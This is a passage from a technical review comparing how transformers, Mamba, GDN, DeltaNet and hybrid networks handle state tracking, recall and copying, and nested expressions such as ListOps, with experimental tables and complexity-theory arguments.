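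Testing on longer sequences helps detect shortcuts, which are methods that work only at the lengths seen in training. Suppose a network trains on strings with at most 40 ones and has to say whether the number of ones is odd. It could count the ones and memorize the right answer for each count up to 40. It would then score perfectly on the training lengths but fail on strings with more ones, because it never learned answers for those counts. A network that flips a state at every 1 would still work on those strings. But a network may also fail on longer sequences because small errors build up in its state or, if it is a transformer, because it uses position vectors that training never updated.

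### How many layers longer sequences need

If transformers and Mamba can't track five cups with a fixed number of layers, they should need more layers as sequences grow. In *The Illusion of State*, Merrill and colleagues tested this on three groups: $A_5$, $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$, and addition modulo 60. Each group has 60 elements, so differences in difficulty come from how the elements combine, not their number. After reading each element, the network gave the combined result so far. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the fewest layers with which a network got more than 90% of sequences entirely right. They trained and tested at the same length, so the experiment measures what a given depth can learn, not whether the network generalizes to longer inputs.

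A nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer for all three groups at every length tested, as did a linear one, a version of S4 in which each token selects a full transition matrix. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer for the two groups in which the order of the elements matters. The transformer never needed fewer layers than S4 or Mamba and often needed more, so Mamba has a slight advantage over transformers on this test.

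The result for $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$ was harder to interpret because TC0 circuits can track this group. Merrill and colleagues suggested that the architectures might be unable to express a solution, or that training might fail to find one. The first explanation applies to Mamba because its multipliers are real, which prevents it from counting modulo 5. For transformers, the result is consistent with either explanation.

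### Parity and modular arithmetic

Lahoti and colleagues tested whether the rotations in Mamba-3 let it track states that Mamba-2 can't. They trained small networks on sequences of up to 160 tokens and tested them at 256, using one layer for parity and three for modular arithmetic. The table gives their results as scaled accuracy, which puts random guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

$$\text{scaled accuracy}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}} .$$

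| Network | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |
| Mamba-3, angle set by position only | 1.56 | 20.70 | 2.62 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.27 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 100.00 | 99.25 | 93.50 |

Since guessing gets parity right half the time, Mamba-2's score of 0.90 means about 50.5% of its answers were correct. In arithmetic with five possible answers, Mamba-3's score of 87.75 would mean about 90% were correct.

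The two altered versions of Mamba-3 in the table both fail, although they keep the rest of the design and one still rotates, but only by position. The improvement over Mamba-2 therefore comes from letting the token set the rotation angle. Lahoti and colleagues describe Mamba-2 as no better than random guessing on these arithmetic tasks, but its score of 47.81 on arithmetic without brackets is far above chance, so it must have learned something that works part of the time.

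These are the best scores from a search over two widths and eight learning rates, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds. The comparison shows that newer attention-free networks can do what Mamba-2 can't, but Lahoti and colleagues didn't include a transformer, so it doesn't show whether these networks do better than transformers.

### Following variables through code

Language models learn by predicting the next token, whereas many state-tracking experiments supply the correct state at every step. Two studies from 2026 make the test more like language modelling by writing the state updates as Python code, and both include transformers.

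For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues generated programs that give five variables the values 0 to 4, swap or reassign them many times, and end with a query for the value of one. The training programs also contained occasional statements that revealed part of the current state. All the networks had four layers and the same width. The number of updates per program rose from 8 to 64 during training, so the test programs with 128 updates were twice as long as any in training. The table shows accuracy on the final answer.

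| Updates | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GDN without them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid without them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

A hybrid with negative eigenvalues also scored 1.00 throughout. The hybrid without them is 96% accurate at the longest training length but only 36% at twice that length, a pattern typical of a shortcut. GDN without negative eigenvalues fails earlier, falling to chance accuracy by 64 updates even though it trained on programs of that length.

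The transformer, by contrast, was already wrong about half the time after four updates. Merrill and colleagues consider this consistent with the limit on fixed-depth transformers. But that limit concerns unbounded inputs, so it can't explain why a four-layer transformer fails on eight updates, the length at which training began. Poor training more likely explains the errors on short programs. The selection of runs may also have made the transformer look worse. Merrill and colleagues tried ten configurations per architecture and kept the one with the highest accuracy at 128 updates. If all the transformers were guessing at that length, the choice among them was random, and another might have done better on short programs.

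Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They trained networks with 280 million parameters on records of interactive Python sessions, in which commands rearranged five variables and print statements showed the value of one. A command could rearrange the variables in any way, not only swap two of them. But code spreads each command over many tokens, which gives DeltaNet, the predecessor of GDN, room for several swaps. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with a print statement after every command at first and after every eighth later.

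DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task in all five training runs and stayed accurate on sessions longer than those in training. The transformer and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did not learn to track the variables reliably. Siems and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. Its accuracy on simple swaps dropped quickly as they spaced out the print statements from one after every command to one after every four, and it didn't learn the task when the commands were arbitrary rearrangements. Its failure makes it less likely that the other transformer failed only because it started from scratch, although 0.6 billion parameters is small for a language model.

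In theory, the successful DeltaNet should track the variables by setting the coefficient $\beta$ to 2, which gives the eigenvalue of −1 needed for an exact swap. Only one head in the network, in layer 12, did so consistently. Restricting that head to non-negative eigenvalues made its predictions much less accurate, whereas restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. This is stronger evidence than a high score, because it shows that the network uses the mechanism from the theory rather than a shortcut that happens to work at the lengths tested.

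Some attention-free networks outperform transformers on state tracking. DeltaNet and GDN with negative eigenvalues clearly beat them in both code experiments. Among other attention-free networks, Mamba needs more layers for longer sequences, just as transformers do, and Mamba-2 fails even the parity task.

### When the code hides some of the updates

In the experiments above, the network could read every update. Real programs often hide some, for instance when a line swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The network then has to track how likely each possible state is. Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrent networks can be worse at this than nonlinear ones.

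Suppose a program runs in mode A or mode B, with equal probability. Each step has a 50% chance of crashing it for good, but after every step a log line shows that it is still running. The log rules out a crash, so the probability of each mode should return to one half after every step. The network therefore has to set the probability of a crash to zero and divide the other two probabilities by their sum. A linear update can set the crash probability to zero, but it can't do the division, because the divisor depends on the state.

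| Probabilities of (crashed, A, B) | Start | Step 1 | Log 1 | Step 2 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, ½, ½ | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, ½, ½ | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, ½, ½ |
| Linear update without division | 0, ½, ½ | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ⅛, ⅛ | 0, ⅛, ⅛ |

The network's output function could do the division, since ⅛ and ⅛ are still in the right proportion. But the numbers halve every round, and in fp16 they become zero after about 24 rounds, leaving the network with no information about the mode.

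In this example, doubling the state at every log line would solve the problem. In general, the right scaling factor depends on how much probability the new information rules out, which depends on the network's previous probability estimates. A nonlinear network can compute this factor at each step.

A linear network can postpone the problem by storing less. For five variables, it needs 120 numbers to store the probability of every arrangement, but only 25 to store the probability that each variable holds each value. With the smaller table, printing a variable resets the matching entry to 1, so the numbers stay large enough as long as the program prints every variable from time to time. They still shrink if the program repeatedly makes uncertain swaps between the same two variables and prints only one of them. Siems and colleagues demonstrate the weakness with constructed examples like these,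 not with trained networks, so how much it matters in practice is unknown.

### How errors end a run

Even when a network can read every update, small errors may accumulate in its state. Lahoti and colleagues tested only up to 1.6 times the training length, and the Olmo Hybrid tests went only up to 2 times, which may be too short to reveal this. But Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequences on which each network, with one layer and with two, was still at least 90% accurate. A dash means that the network did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

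| Network | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Three cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| AUSSM (diagonal, pure rotations) | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| GDN | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (several GDN matrices per token) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
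| Linear network with a dense matrix and token-dependent gates | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

These are the best results from a search over settings and three random seeds, so a typical run may do worse. Even so, only the nonlinear networks reached 1,000 updates on every task. Most of the linear ones worked beyond the training length but failed on longer sequences. One-layer Mamba-3, for example, was still accurate on parity at 200 updates but not at 300. Its perfect score in the test by Lahoti and colleagues, at 1.6 times the training length, therefore doesn't show that it can compute parity for sequences of any length.

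Chung and colleagues explain these limits by comparing two distances inside the network. One is the average distance between the network's state and the typical state for the same correct answer. The other is the smallest distance between the typical states for two different answers. When the first exceeds half of the second, some states may be closer to a wrong answer than to the right one. If the error grows by a fixed amount $\eta$ per step and the typical states are $M$ apart, this happens after about

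$$T\approx\frac{M}{2\eta}$$

steps. In the networks that learned to track three cups, the step at which the average error crossed this threshold correlated strongly with the longest sequence they passed ($r=0.87$ on a logarithmic scale). They usually kept working for some time after the crossing. At the longest length they passed, the average error was typically about equal to the full distance between two typical states, or twice the threshold. The measure therefore predicts which networks will last longer better than it predicts the exact step at which they fail.

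They also added random noise to the state at step 20 and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same input. In the nonlinear networks, the difference shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in Mamba and Mamba-3, but this happened because their multipliers make the whole state decay, so they lose the information they are tracking along with the noise.

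Parity is a weak test of error correction. An update that switches between even and odd can also reverse the sign of an existing error. The next such update reverses it again, so a single error need not grow, and the network can keep giving the right answer without correcting the error. This helps explain why several linear networks reached 1,000 on parity but only 100 to 400 on the other tasks.

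### Groups that networks can express but don't learn

Some networks fail even at their training lengths, which accumulated error can't explain. Shakerinava and colleagues trained diagonal SSMs with one or more layers on a range of groups, including parity, addition modulo 60 and the three-cup game. The multilayer networks often failed to learn groups in which order matters, including groups that the researchers had proved such networks can track.

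Chung and colleagues' results show the same gap. Two diagonal layers are enough to express the three-cup game, and both Mamba-3 and AUSSM can produce the necessary rotations. But two-layer AUSSM never learned the task, and two-layer Mamba-3 passed at length 60 but not at 100. Adding a second layer also made AUSSM worse at parity, which it had tracked for 1,000 updates with one layer. The second layer could have passed on the first layer's answer, so this is a failure of training. Training may be difficult partly because the upper layer can't learn which way to rotate until the lower layer tracks the sign correctly.

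Networks can also pass a test on a group that they can't express. The version of Mamba with negative multipliers tracked three cups for 100 updates with a single layer, although no single diagonal layer can do so indefinitely. It also added modulo 6 for 100 updates, although doing so at every length requires complex multipliers. Neither a high score at one length nor a low score is enough to show whether an architecture can express a task. Theory and experiment agree for Mamba on parity. No choice of weights works at every length, and the best trained network was accurate at 60 updates but not at 100.

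## Testing recall and copying

To track five cups, a network only has to store their current order, however many swaps it has read. Recall needs much more memory. If the network reads a phone book before it receives the name to look up, it has to store every entry, and a fixed-size state has to hold them all. Copying is the extreme case, because the network has to output everything it has read.

### How much a fixed state can hold

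A random token from a vocabulary of $V$ possibilities carries $\log_2 V$ bits, so a network that copies $n$ of them has to store $n\log_2 V$ bits. For random letters that is 4.7 bits each, or about 1,410 bits for a string of 300. A state of $S$ bits can take only $2^S$ different values. Jelassi and colleagues turn this into a limit on accuracy. Once the network has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so it can produce at most $2^S$ different copies, while there are $V^n$ equally likely strings. The share of strings it copies correctly is therefore at most

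$$\frac{2^S}{V^n}=2^{-(n\log_2 V-S)} .$$

If the state is one bit too small, the network fails on at least half of the strings. If it is ten bits too small, the network copies at most one string in 1,024. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger network does no better unless its state is also bigger.

Transformers also have to store those bits. Jelassi and colleagues show that a transformer can copy with a cache within logarithmic factors of the minimum size, so the growing cache isn't wasteful for this task.

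The limit is loose for real networks. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and most language models have far larger states. A full state therefore usually can't explain why a recurrent network fails on a short input.

### Copying strings

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies by finding the last few characters it wrote in the input and outputting the character that follows them there. Suppose the input is "banjo bank" and the network is about to write the final letter. The last three characters, "ban", occur twice in the input, once before a "j" and once before a "k", but the last five, "o ban", occur only once, so matching five characters gives the correct letter, "k". In a string of 300 random letters, the chance that any five-letter sequence occurs twice is below 1%.

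Trained transformers seem to use the same method. When the researchers planted repeated sequences in the input, accuracy began to fall only when the repeats reached five letters.

"Repeat After Me" (Jelassi et al., 2024) compared transformers with Mamba at about 160 million parameters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In a second experiment, the networks trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, and were then tested on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually. The transformers' accuracy on long strings depended heavily on how they encoded position. Those with rotary embeddings did much worse than those with no position encoding, and the best variant,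 in which some attention heads see only the last few tokens, was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

Fifty random letters carry only 235 bits, so a full state can't explain why Mamba failed on slightly longer strings. It more likely learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths used in training.

In one task, the network received a long string and a short sequence from it, and had to return the letters that followed that sequence. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the short sequence came at the end. When the sequence came first, Mamba was perfect on longer strings and outperformed most of the transformers. It could then scan for the sequence and ignore everything else, which takes very little memory.

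The gap also appears in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with the Pythia transformers, which are slightly worse at predicting text. But a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at copying long passages and at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Seventy ten-digit numbers carry at most about 2,300 bits, so limited storage alone again probably doesn't explain the gap, even allowing for the names. Shuffling the words of a passage hurt both architectures, Mamba more so, and the largest Mamba model copied no shuffled passages of 300 tokens correctly. Shuffled text is harder to compress, which is a disadvantage for a network that has to compress whatever it reads.

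### How much recall matters in ordinary text

Average language scores hide this weakness because few tokens depend on recall. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, some with attention and some built from convolutions and gates. To measure how many tokens depend on recall, they picked out those that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. For instance, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared, "Rice" is a good guess after the next "Tim". They excluded pairs that were common in the training data, since a model could have memorized those.

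Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between the attention-free models and the transformers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer's perplexity on recall tokens was 2.0, against 3.8 for two attention-free models, Hyena and RWKV. On all other tokens the three were nearly equal, at 10.6 for the transformer, 10.8 for Hyena and 10.5 for RWKV. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on recall tokens than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

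This was surprising because networks of this kind had already passed artificial recall tests. Those tests had only one question per input and fewer than 50 different symbols. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall, with many questions at varying distances and a large vocabulary. They proved that gated convolutions need to become wider as the input gets longer, while attention doesn't. A convolution's weights depend only on the distance between two tokens, so the network must be able to handle every distance at which a match might occur.

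Mamba computes its weights from the tokens, so this proof doesn't cover it, and it does better on the test. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that a well-tuned Mamba can solve the task even when the sequence is much longer than the network is wide, although the result is very sensitive to the learning rate. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) predicts, from a model's dimensions, how many facts it can recall and how large a vocabulary they can come from. The predictions closely match experiments on the artificial task, but the theory covers a simplified, linear Mamba, and nobody has yet shown that the same formulas hold for language modelling.

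### How each architecture finds a stored item

In the simplest recall task, the network receives pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then a single "C", and should output "3". Attention solves this in two steps, known as induction. The first layer copies information about the first "C" to the position of the "3" that follows it. The second layer matches the final "C" against that position and returns the "3". This explains why, in *Revisiting associative recall*, transformers with two layers always solved the task but those with one layer failed at any width.

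In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) checked which mechanism small two-layer networks had learned. Their inputs contained 32 pairs drawn from 8,192 symbols. They replaced the key (the first "C" in the example) with another symbol, so the network could no longer find the answer. Then they restored the original internal signal at one position between the two layers to see whether the network could find the answer again.

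In the widest transformer, restoring the signal at the "3" raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 100%, as induction predicts. In the widest Mamba, restoring it there made almost no difference. Restoring it at the final "C" raised the probability from 5% to 90%, because Mamba's first layer had already found the answer by itself.

Mamba could do this because of the short convolution, which comes before the SSM in each layer and mixes every token with the three before it. The SSM computes what it writes to its state, $B_tx_t$, from the signal at position $t$ alone. When it reads the "3", the signal there doesn't link the "3" to "C" unless an earlier component has added that information. In most of the trained networks, the short convolution brought the key and its value together one position later, at the start of the next pair. Mamba failed the task when the convolution was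 removed or covered only the current token, but learned it when the convolution also covered one previous token.

The widest versions of the networks differed greatly in the probability they gave to the right answer:

| Network | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% |
| Based (short convolutions and linear attention) | 98.5% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
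| H3 | 1.0% |

Based, which is attention-free despite its linear attention layers, nearly matched the transformer and, like the transformer, used induction.

Mamba doesn't always need the short convolution. Arora, Rathi and colleagues also built a task called Associative Treecall, in which a grammar generates the input as a tree and related symbols may be several tokens apart, like "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken". Without short convolutions, Mamba gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, and it had learned two-layer induction much like a transformer's. Its recurrent layers can therefore link two tokens by themselves. However, this task used only 20 symbols, and some pairings were more likely than others, so it may have been easier to learn than the first task.

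Mamba-3 has no separate short convolution. Its state update includes a contribution from the previous token, which, together with added bias terms, makes the convolution unnecessary for language modelling. When Lahoti and colleagues added the convolution back to a 440-million-parameter model, perplexity worsened slightly, from 15.72 to 15.85.

### A few heads do most of the work

Large language models also use a two-step method. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies how the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and two Mamba models of similar size answer MMLU questions. The model has to reply with the letter of an option, so it must both know the fact and find the right option in the prompt. One attention head, the gather head, condenses each option into the last token of its line. Another, the aggregate head, reads those summaries and picks out the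 right one.

Llama still scored 66% on MMLU after being cut down to the parts it needed for that benchmark. Disabling either of the two heads then reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

The Mamba models learned the same two steps but carried them out less precisely. Their heads also picked up signals from neighbouring tokens, which blurred the summaries. The cut-down Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score. A Mamba-2 model needed two to keep 95%, and a model based on the original Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

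Bick and colleagues then tested how much of the gap came from these heads. They trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one at a time and assembled them into a complete model. It scored 64% on tests of factual knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, and restoring just one head of that layer raised it to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. The Mamba-2 layers had never been trained together, so 33% probably understates what the architecture can do. Still, such a large gain from one layer suggests that the retrieval problem is concentrated in a small part of the network. This also explains why hybrids need so few attention layers.

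### Retrieval scores at 1.5 billion parameters

In a more direct comparison, Lahoti and colleagues trained a transformer and several attention-free models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The first six rows of the table are tests on real text. FDA and SWDE require extracting specific details from loosely structured documents, and the other four are question-answering sets. The last three rows are "needle" tests, in which a model must find a single fact hidden in a long filler text. Each of those rows gives the score at 2,048 tokens and then at 4,096, twice the training length.

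| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| SWDE | 48.9 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 32.7 |
| SQuAD | 46.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Natural Questions | 31.7 | 25.1 | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| TriviaQA | 67.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| DROP | 26.4 | 28.5 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Needle 1 | 100 / 0 | 99.6 / 62.0 | 100 / 88.2 | 100 / 99.8 |
| Needle 2 | 100 / 0 | 53.8 / 11.8 | 95.4 / 50.6 | 93.8 / 49.8 |
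| Needle 3 | 99.4 / 0 | 87.4 / 13.4 | 81.4 / 34.2 | 68.4 / 34.2 |

The transformer scored more than twice as high as any attention-free model on FDA, but the differences on TriviaQA and DROP were small. Mamba-3 beat the same transformer on the average of the standard language tests, so its low FDA score doesn't come from being a weaker model overall. Mamba-3 tracks state better than Mamba-2 but scored about the same on FDA. Adding one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers raised the FDA score to 65.9, above the transformer's.

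At 4,096 tokens the ranking reverses. The transformer failed every needle test completely, while Mamba-3 and GDN still found the fact at least a third of the time, and in some cases nearly always. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's rotary position embedding may be responsible, which would fit the copying results above. Not all transformers fail this way. Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer with extra training on long texts, scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, the collection that the needle tests come from, while Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0. The needle results therefore show that recurrent models cope better than this particular transformer with lengths they weren't trained on, but not that they have better recall.

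### Why GDN fails on 128 bits

For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues also tested recall in small networks. Each input was a line of code containing a list of zeros and ones, followed by an index such as 36, and the network had to give the bit at that index. The networks trained on lists of 128 bits, so the test involved no unfamiliar lengths. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Bits in the list | 32 | 64 | 128 |
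|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Hybrid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Merrill and colleagues take this as matching the theory, in which a fixed-size state can't hold an ever-longer list. But 128 bits is tiny compared with this network's state. The network had four layers of four heads, with a head size of 64. By their definition of GDN, each head's state is then a 128 × 64 matrix, or 8,192 numbers, which is 64 numbers for every bit in the list. The whole network's state has 131,072 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 16,000 times the size of the list.

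The scores suggest a limit on how many bits the network can recall. If it recalls some of the bits and is at chance on the rest, an accuracy of 0.68 on the 128-bit list means it recalls about 45 bits. The same calculation gives about 42 for the 64-bit list. The 256 test programs at each length are too few to distinguish these two estimates.

One possible cause is the way GDN addresses its memory. Its keys here have 64 dimensions, so at most 64 of them can be at right angles to one another. Once a head uses more keys than that, reading one entry also picks up traces of others. The network could avoid this by dividing the list among its heads or by storing several bits under one key, but it would have to learn such a scheme in training. It would also have to learn to number the bits, since the list doesn't give their indices. Capacity can't explain the failure, but the experiment used only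 one network size, so it can't separate the effects of addressing and training.

### Recall after the pointers have moved

Real code often combines recall with state tracking. Suppose a program defines the list 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and sets five variables a, b, c, d and e to the indices 4, 1, 0, 2 and 5, counting from zero. It then swaps a with c, then c with e, and reads the bit at index e. The swaps change e from 5 to 4, so the program reads a 1 instead of the 0 at index 5. Merrill and colleagues call this combination state-based recall.

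They prove that a hybrid of GDN and attention can solve the task for any number of swaps and any list length, while neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent network can. The proof for transformers assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, because the task includes the five-cup game. The proof for recurrent networks needs no such assumption, because the task without swaps is ordinary recall, and a long enough list will exceed the capacity of any fixed-size state.

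The hybrid can solve the task with a single change of layer type, in either order. GDN layers can track the swaps first, and an attention layer can then fetch the bit at the final index. Or attention can first fetch the five bits that the variables point to, and GDN layers can then swap the bits instead of the indices.

In the matching experiment, the number of swaps equalled the number of items in the list. The networks trained on lists of up to 64 items. Guessing would again score 0.5.

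| Swaps, and bits in the list | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hybrid without them | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The pattern fits the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the individual failures. GDN begins to fail at the same list length as in the plain recall test and with similar scores, so the swaps seem to add little difficulty for it. It again fails at recall, even though its state has plenty of room for a list of that length. As in the plain state-tracking test, the transformer already makes mistakes with four swaps, which are too few for its fixed depth to be the cause. The clearest result is the hybrid's perfect score at twice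 the training length, and it needs both of its parts to achieve this. With attention but no negative eigenvalues, it scores little better than chance at 128.

### Improving recall without attention

*Just read twice* (2024) proposes to improve recall without changing the network, by giving a recurrent model its input twice. If a prompt contains a phone book, a question, and then both again, the model has already read the question when it reaches the phone book for the second time. It then has to store only one phone number, or about 33 bits, instead of all of them. The experiment by Jelassi and colleagues in which the question came first shows how much this can help. Reading twice doubles the reading time, which still grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A second reading can't help with copying a random string, because the network still has to store the whole string.

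Another approach is to let the tokens determine how far back the network looks. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues added a special filter to a convolutional network in fewer than a tenth of its layers. When a pair of tokens occurred twice, the filter shifted the text by the distance between the two occurrences, so that the earlier continuation lined up with the current position. With additions of this kind, the network predicted text better than the transformer did. However, a hand-written rule found the repeated pairs by exact comparison, which is much of what attention normally does. The rule would also fail to match two different words with the same meaning.

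The most direct remedy is a larger state. *Revisiting associative recall* found that single-layer recurrent networks improved steadily as they got wider. But a larger state takes more memory and time per token, which reduces these networks' main advantage over transformers. To copy every random text that a transformer can, a recurrent network would need a state nearly as large as the smallest cache that suffices for the transformer.

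## Testing nested expressions, and networks built as trees

In state tracking and recall, a network can deal with its input in the order in which it arrives. A nested expression is harder because the part to work out first may be anywhere. The standard test is ListOps, in which operations on digits contain further operations and every result is again a single digit. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) gives this example:

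SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8))

SUMMOD adds its arguments and keeps the last digit of the sum. The two MINs contain only digits, so they come first and give 2 and 3. Then MAX(2, 7) gives 7, and SUMMOD(7, 3) gives 0. The expression has depth 3, because its longest chain of nested operations is SUMMOD, MAX, MIN. Test expressions can have depth 20 and a thousand tokens or more. A random guess is right about one time in ten.

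### What nesting demands of each architecture

On the digits 0 and 1, MIN acts as AND and MAX as OR, so ListOps includes the evaluation of Boolean formulas such as (1 AND 0) OR 1. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete, like the five-cup game. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed stack of transformer layers or of Mamba layers can evaluate every formula.

Since GDN with negative eigenvalues can follow the five cups, one might expect it to evaluate formulas too. But a recurrent network also runs into a memory problem. In Polish notation, each operator comes before its arguments, so ((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 0 becomes

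AND OR AND 1 0 1 0

The network reads all three operators before the first value, and it must apply them in reverse order. With $n$ operators at the start, there are $2^n$ possible strings of ANDs and ORs. Any two of these strings give different answers for some choice of values, so the state needs at least $n$ bits to distinguish them all. A state with a fixed number of bits therefore can't distinguish them all once $n$ exceeds that number.

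Putting each operator after its arguments solves the problem for this formula, which becomes 1 0 AND 1 OR 0 AND. The network then only has to keep one running result. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) proves a general version of this for questions that break down into a binary tree of smaller questions. If the input always starts with the branch that needs more memory, a nonlinear recurrent network has to hold at most about $\log_2 n$ unfinished results for a tree of $n$ nodes, or about 20 for a million nodes. A bad order can force it to store a number of bits proportional to $n$. The paper also constructs a transformer that answers these questions with about one layer per level of the tree.

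In Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can evaluate formulas when blank tokens are appended to the input. These tokens add no information but give the network more positions to compute in. The proof again uses Barrington's theorem. The attention layers use the blank positions to rewrite the formula as a five-cup game, and the GDN layers then follow the swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent network can evaluate every formula, even with the blanks. The number of blanks is polynomial in the length of the formula, which could be very large, and it is not known whether a hybrid can manage without them.

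A transformer can also evaluate formulas if its depth grows with input length. A looped transformer gets this depth by applying the same layers repeatedly. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* that, for a formula of length $n$ whose operators follow their arguments, a number of loops proportional to $\log n$ is enough. Each loop evaluates every operator whose arguments are known, and for lopsided formulas a shortcut halves the remaining depth each time. The construction needs no blank tokens.

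After training, the best of five looped transformers reached only 75% accuracy on these formulas, compared with 67% for the best fixed-depth transformer. When operators were placed between their arguments, as in ordinary notation, looping alone lowered accuracy from 80% to 78%.

### Composing two children into a parent

A recursive network does its work in the order that the nesting requires. It represents each token as a vector, and a small network called the cell combines two neighbouring vectors, the children, into one vector of the same size, the parent. The same cell then combines parents with their neighbours until a single vector, the root, stands for the whole input. (TreeGPT, despite its name, passes information along a chain of neighbours and not up a tree.)

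The choice of tree determines how many steps must happen one after another. *Recursion in Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) illustrates this with 7 + 9 × 5 − 2, treating each digit and operator as a token. A tree that respects the order of operations has four levels. An ordinary recurrent network, whose tree is a chain, needs seven. A balanced tree, which always merges neighbours in pairs, needs only three, but it merges "7 +" with "9 ×" before combining the 9 with the 5.

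Early recursive networks used a simple feedforward cell. Their training signal faded as it passed down through deep trees, a problem that *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) gives as the background to Tree-LSTM, introduced in 2015. Tree-LSTM adapts the gates of the LSTM to trees. Many later networks use a different gated cell, which computes the parent $p$ from the children $c_L$ and $c_R$ as

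$$[l;\,r;\,g;\,h]=W_2\,\mathrm{GeLU}\!\left(W_1[c_L;\,c_R]+b_1\right)+b_2,$$

$$p=\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\sigma(l)\odot c_L+\sigma(r)\odot c_R+\sigma(g)\odot h\right).$$

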